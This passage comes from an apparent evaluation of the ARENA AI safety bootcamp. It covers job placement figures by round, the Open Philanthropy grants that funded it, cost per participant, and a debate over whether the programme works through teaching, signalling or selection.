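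At the end of later rounds, ARENA asked participants whether they had a full-time AI safety position starting within four months, and whether they were applying for one or planning to.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed full-time positions | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8, most of them arranged before the course | 19 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
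| 7.0 | 29 | No count published; 4 people in hiring processes | 24 or 25 |

ARENA explained that most of the eight people with offers in the fifth round, which appears to have the best result, already had them when they arrived and wanted to prepare for the work. ARENA had also chosen more experienced people than before, and eight of the 28 participants were already alignment researchers. One participant, Liza Tennant of University College London, gave a guest talk in the round's reinforcement learning week, and by the sixth round she was a researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA may have helped her, but she already had good prospects, since she could teach part of the course while taking it.

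A few participants themselves credited the programme. ARENA reported that one person in the sixth round had found a part-time job through the programme and that at least two others had entered recruitment processes because of it. In the seventh round, one of the four people in hiring processes told ARENA that this was a direct result of doing the course at LISA.

The figures for people applying or planning to apply are weaker evidence, because anyone who takes five weeks off for an AI safety bootcamp probably already wants to work in AI safety. ARENA's reports on these rounds do not include the number of participants who had such plans beforehand. ARENA did ask participants before and after the course how confident they were that the field was right for them. The average rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 10, from starting scores of 7.7 or higher.

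Even a reliable placement rate from another round would be of little help with a group of 11. Suppose each of the 11 had the fourth round's chance of having a job at the end, which was 4 in 33, or about 12%. They would get 1.3 jobs between them on average (11 × 4/33). The chance that none of them would have a job is 29/33 multiplied by itself 11 times:

(29/33)¹¹ ≈ 0.24, or 24%

There would be a 37% chance of exactly one job and a 39% chance of two or more. The same course with the same success rate could easily have led to no jobs or three, so a funder could not tell from the count whether it had gone badly or well. At the fifth round's rate of 8 in 28, the average would be 3.1 jobs and the chance of none would be about 2%.

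The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance and that one person's result does not affect another's. It illustrates how much outcomes vary in small groups and does not estimate what happened to the third round's participants.

### Which grant paid for the third round

Open Philanthropy first supported ARENA with a grant of $18,800. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records a larger one in May 2023, the month the second round began. Open Philanthropy paired this with a grant to Conjecture, an AI company that was to host the programme. The published grants are:

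| Date | Recipient | Amount | Round it probably funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 | Unclear |
| May 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 | Second |
| May 2023 | Conjecture | $223,569 | Second |
| Probably November 2023 | ARENA | £100,000 ($127,350) | Third |
| July 2024 | ARENA | £245,895 ($318,272) | Fourth |
| January 2025 | ARENA | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | Fifth to seventh |

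Open Philanthropy probably made the £100,000 grant in November 2023, for the third round. It didn't name a round or give a date in its announcement, except to say that the grant followed support in February 2023. The best clue is that Open Philanthropy described its July 2024 grant as following support in November 2023, and none of the other published grants fits that month. It also filed the £100,000 grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the heading it used for ARENA's earlier grants, and had switched to a different heading by July 2024. The timing also fits the third round, since the call for it went out in November 2023.

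A secondary database lists a different amount for the November 2023 grant. This may reflect a revision, because Open Philanthropy does change its published figures. For example, it originally listed the January 2025 grant as £817,200 and later updated it to £845,790. The £100,000 grant very likely paid for ARENA 3.0, but the final sum could have been different.

If all £100,000 went on the third round, that is about £9,100 for each of the 11 participants. ARENA's advertised contributions to travel, housing and visas would have come to £22,000 at most. The rest presumably went on staff, food, desks and computing, and perhaps on the virtual programme. The two grants for the second round total $369,734, almost three times as much, so the organisers seem to have kept to the "much tighter budget" they had planned.

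The fourth round's grant works out at about £7,500 per participant, although that round was a week longer and ARENA paid more of people's expenses. A larger group probably lowered the fixed costs of staff and course material per person. These figures are grants divided by headcounts, so actual spending could have been higher or lower.

### Whether the money was well spent

A reader commented on the fourth round's report that it was impossible to judge cost-effectiveness without knowing what the programme had cost. Two participants had become less sure that AI safety was right for them, and ARENA had called the bootcamp a "comparatively low-cost" way for people to test this. The reader doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was cheap compared with, for example, a hackathon run by Apart, which is a short research event.

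James Fox replied that ARENA was confident it was among the most cost-effective technical training programmes in AI safety. He said it was highly selective, so all its participants had the potential to contribute, and that an additional participant cost relatively little because ARENA paid for travel and accommodation but no stipend. Four people had moved straight into AI safety jobs and 24 more were pursuing them. He thought losing two out of 33 was a low rate. He also thought a hackathon could give people initial exposure but could not replace four weeks of training.

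Fox was right that ARENA saved money by paying no stipend. MATS paid its participants $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni who answered its survey said they would have attended without a stipend. But paying no stipend reduces the cost of each additional participant, which matters mainly to a funder deciding whether to enlarge a round. Deciding whether to hold a round at all also means counting the cost of staff, teaching and the office, which is a large share of the total for 11 people.

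His point about selectivity both supports and weakens the case for ARENA's impact, because strong participants are more likely to do valuable work after the course but also more likely to have done it anyway.

Fox did not give the budget. Another reader found the £245,895 grant and asked whether it had paid for these results, how four people had completed entire hiring processes in about a month, and what would have happened without ARENA. No one answered in the thread. Dividing the grant by the four jobs gives about £61,500 per job. The true cost per job would be lower if many of the other 24 later found work partly because of ARENA, and higher if some of the four would have been hired anyway.

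### Teaching, signalling and selection

A former participant who gets a good job may have learned something at ARENA that made them better at it. Or the employer may have been impressed that ARENA had accepted them (signalling). ARENA may also have made no difference, because it picked someone who already had the qualities employers were looking for (selection). Job counts would look the same in all three cases.

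*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former TA who was by then a research manager at MATS, argued that the programme works mainly as a signal to other programmes. It said ARENA's exercises leave out the decisions that research involves, such as how to design an experiment, so it proposed replacing the course with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on practical engineering. Applicants would need to know the existing exercises already and would take an automated test on them.

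The author offered two pieces of evidence for signalling. Many participants had done AI safety research before ARENA. At least four people from ARBOx had also gone on to elite fellowships after only two weeks, which suggested that ARENA's extra three weeks added little.

James Hindmarch accepted that signalling was part of the benefit, as it is for any good programme, but thought this evidence was weak, because people might do well after ARBOx if a structured course makes them stronger applicants. The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The four probably would have had a very good chance of winning those fellowships without ARBOx, the author said, because these programmes all select people in similar ways.

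That is an argument about selection. The difference between selection and the effect of ARENA's name matters to a funder, because ARENA has not changed anyone's career if selection explains everything. If the name gets someone hired, ARENA has changed that person's career, though possibly by displacing an equally good candidate.

Other commenters gave reasons to think the teaching matters. An ARBOx organiser said that participants rated its help with technical skills at 9.15 out of 10, much higher than its value as a signal, and that people with more research experience found it no less useful for those skills. The organiser also thought much of ARBOx's value came from giving participants confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which might explain why two weeks could be enough. Another commenter noted that people sometimes do ARENA after MATS, when they have little to gain from adding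 another programme to their CV. The MATS alumnus who valued the skills they had gained through ARENA fits this description.

One former ARENA participant listed "the validation of being accepted into the program" among the most valuable things they had received, along with confidence, friendships and time at LISA. Participants feel this benefit of being selected whether or not an employer notices. Since the fifth round, ARENA has also given participants a certificate for their LinkedIn profiles, which makes their selection more visible.

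Hindmarch mentioned that ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants near the borderline for acceptance and found that attending affected them. This could be stronger evidence than opinions, because the last person accepted and the first person rejected are usually about equally good. If the accepted applicants do clearly better afterwards, ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But ARENA has not published the comparison. Hindmarch did not say which rounds it covered, how many people it included, how ARENA measured success or how large the effect was. He also acknowledged that signalling could explain the result, since borderline applicants who get in receive both the teaching and the ARENA name. The result also may not apply to the strongest participants, who have the best chance of succeeding without ARENA.

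It might be possible to separate the effect of ARENA's teaching from the effect of being accepted by comparing participants with people who were accepted but did not attend, such as the five who missed the fifth round. But there are very few such people, and some stayed away for reasons that affect their careers, like the person who gave up a place in the sixth round to take another job.

ARENA could not have learned much from either method in the third round alone, because with 11 places, only a few people would have been near the borderline on each side.

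By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than the original post suggested. The author believed ARENA was better than no ARENA, because people work much harder there than they would at home, and said the real question was whether four weeks of research projects would be better still. Hindmarch expected they would be for people who already knew the material, but he doubted that enough such people would apply, since most people struggle to get through the exercises alone. He also thought the field already had many research programmes and few that taught the basics.

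### Asking participants again later

Organisers can also check what participants are doing months or years later. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them replied (46%). Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. About 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme.

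MATS then asked alumni whether and how it had helped them. Among those who had got past the first round of job interviews, 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Among those who had published, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS also asked whether it had done any harm, and one person thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

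These questions come much closer than ARENA's job counts to measuring what the programme caused, and they also distinguish skills from signalling. But respondents still have to guess what would have happened without ARENA, and gratitude may affect these answers too.

The reported 78% also leaves out alumni who didn't reply. If the 72 who did were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 in total, and about 56 of them are known to have been working in alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni who have left the field are probably less likely to reply, so the 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

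O'Rourke and McDougall had similarly planned to contact participants about six months after the second round and ask whether ARENA had helped them get hired, whether they used what they had learned, and whether the people they had met there had been useful to them. No published results have been found. The six-month mark fell at the end of December 2023, about a week before McDougall began teaching the third round.
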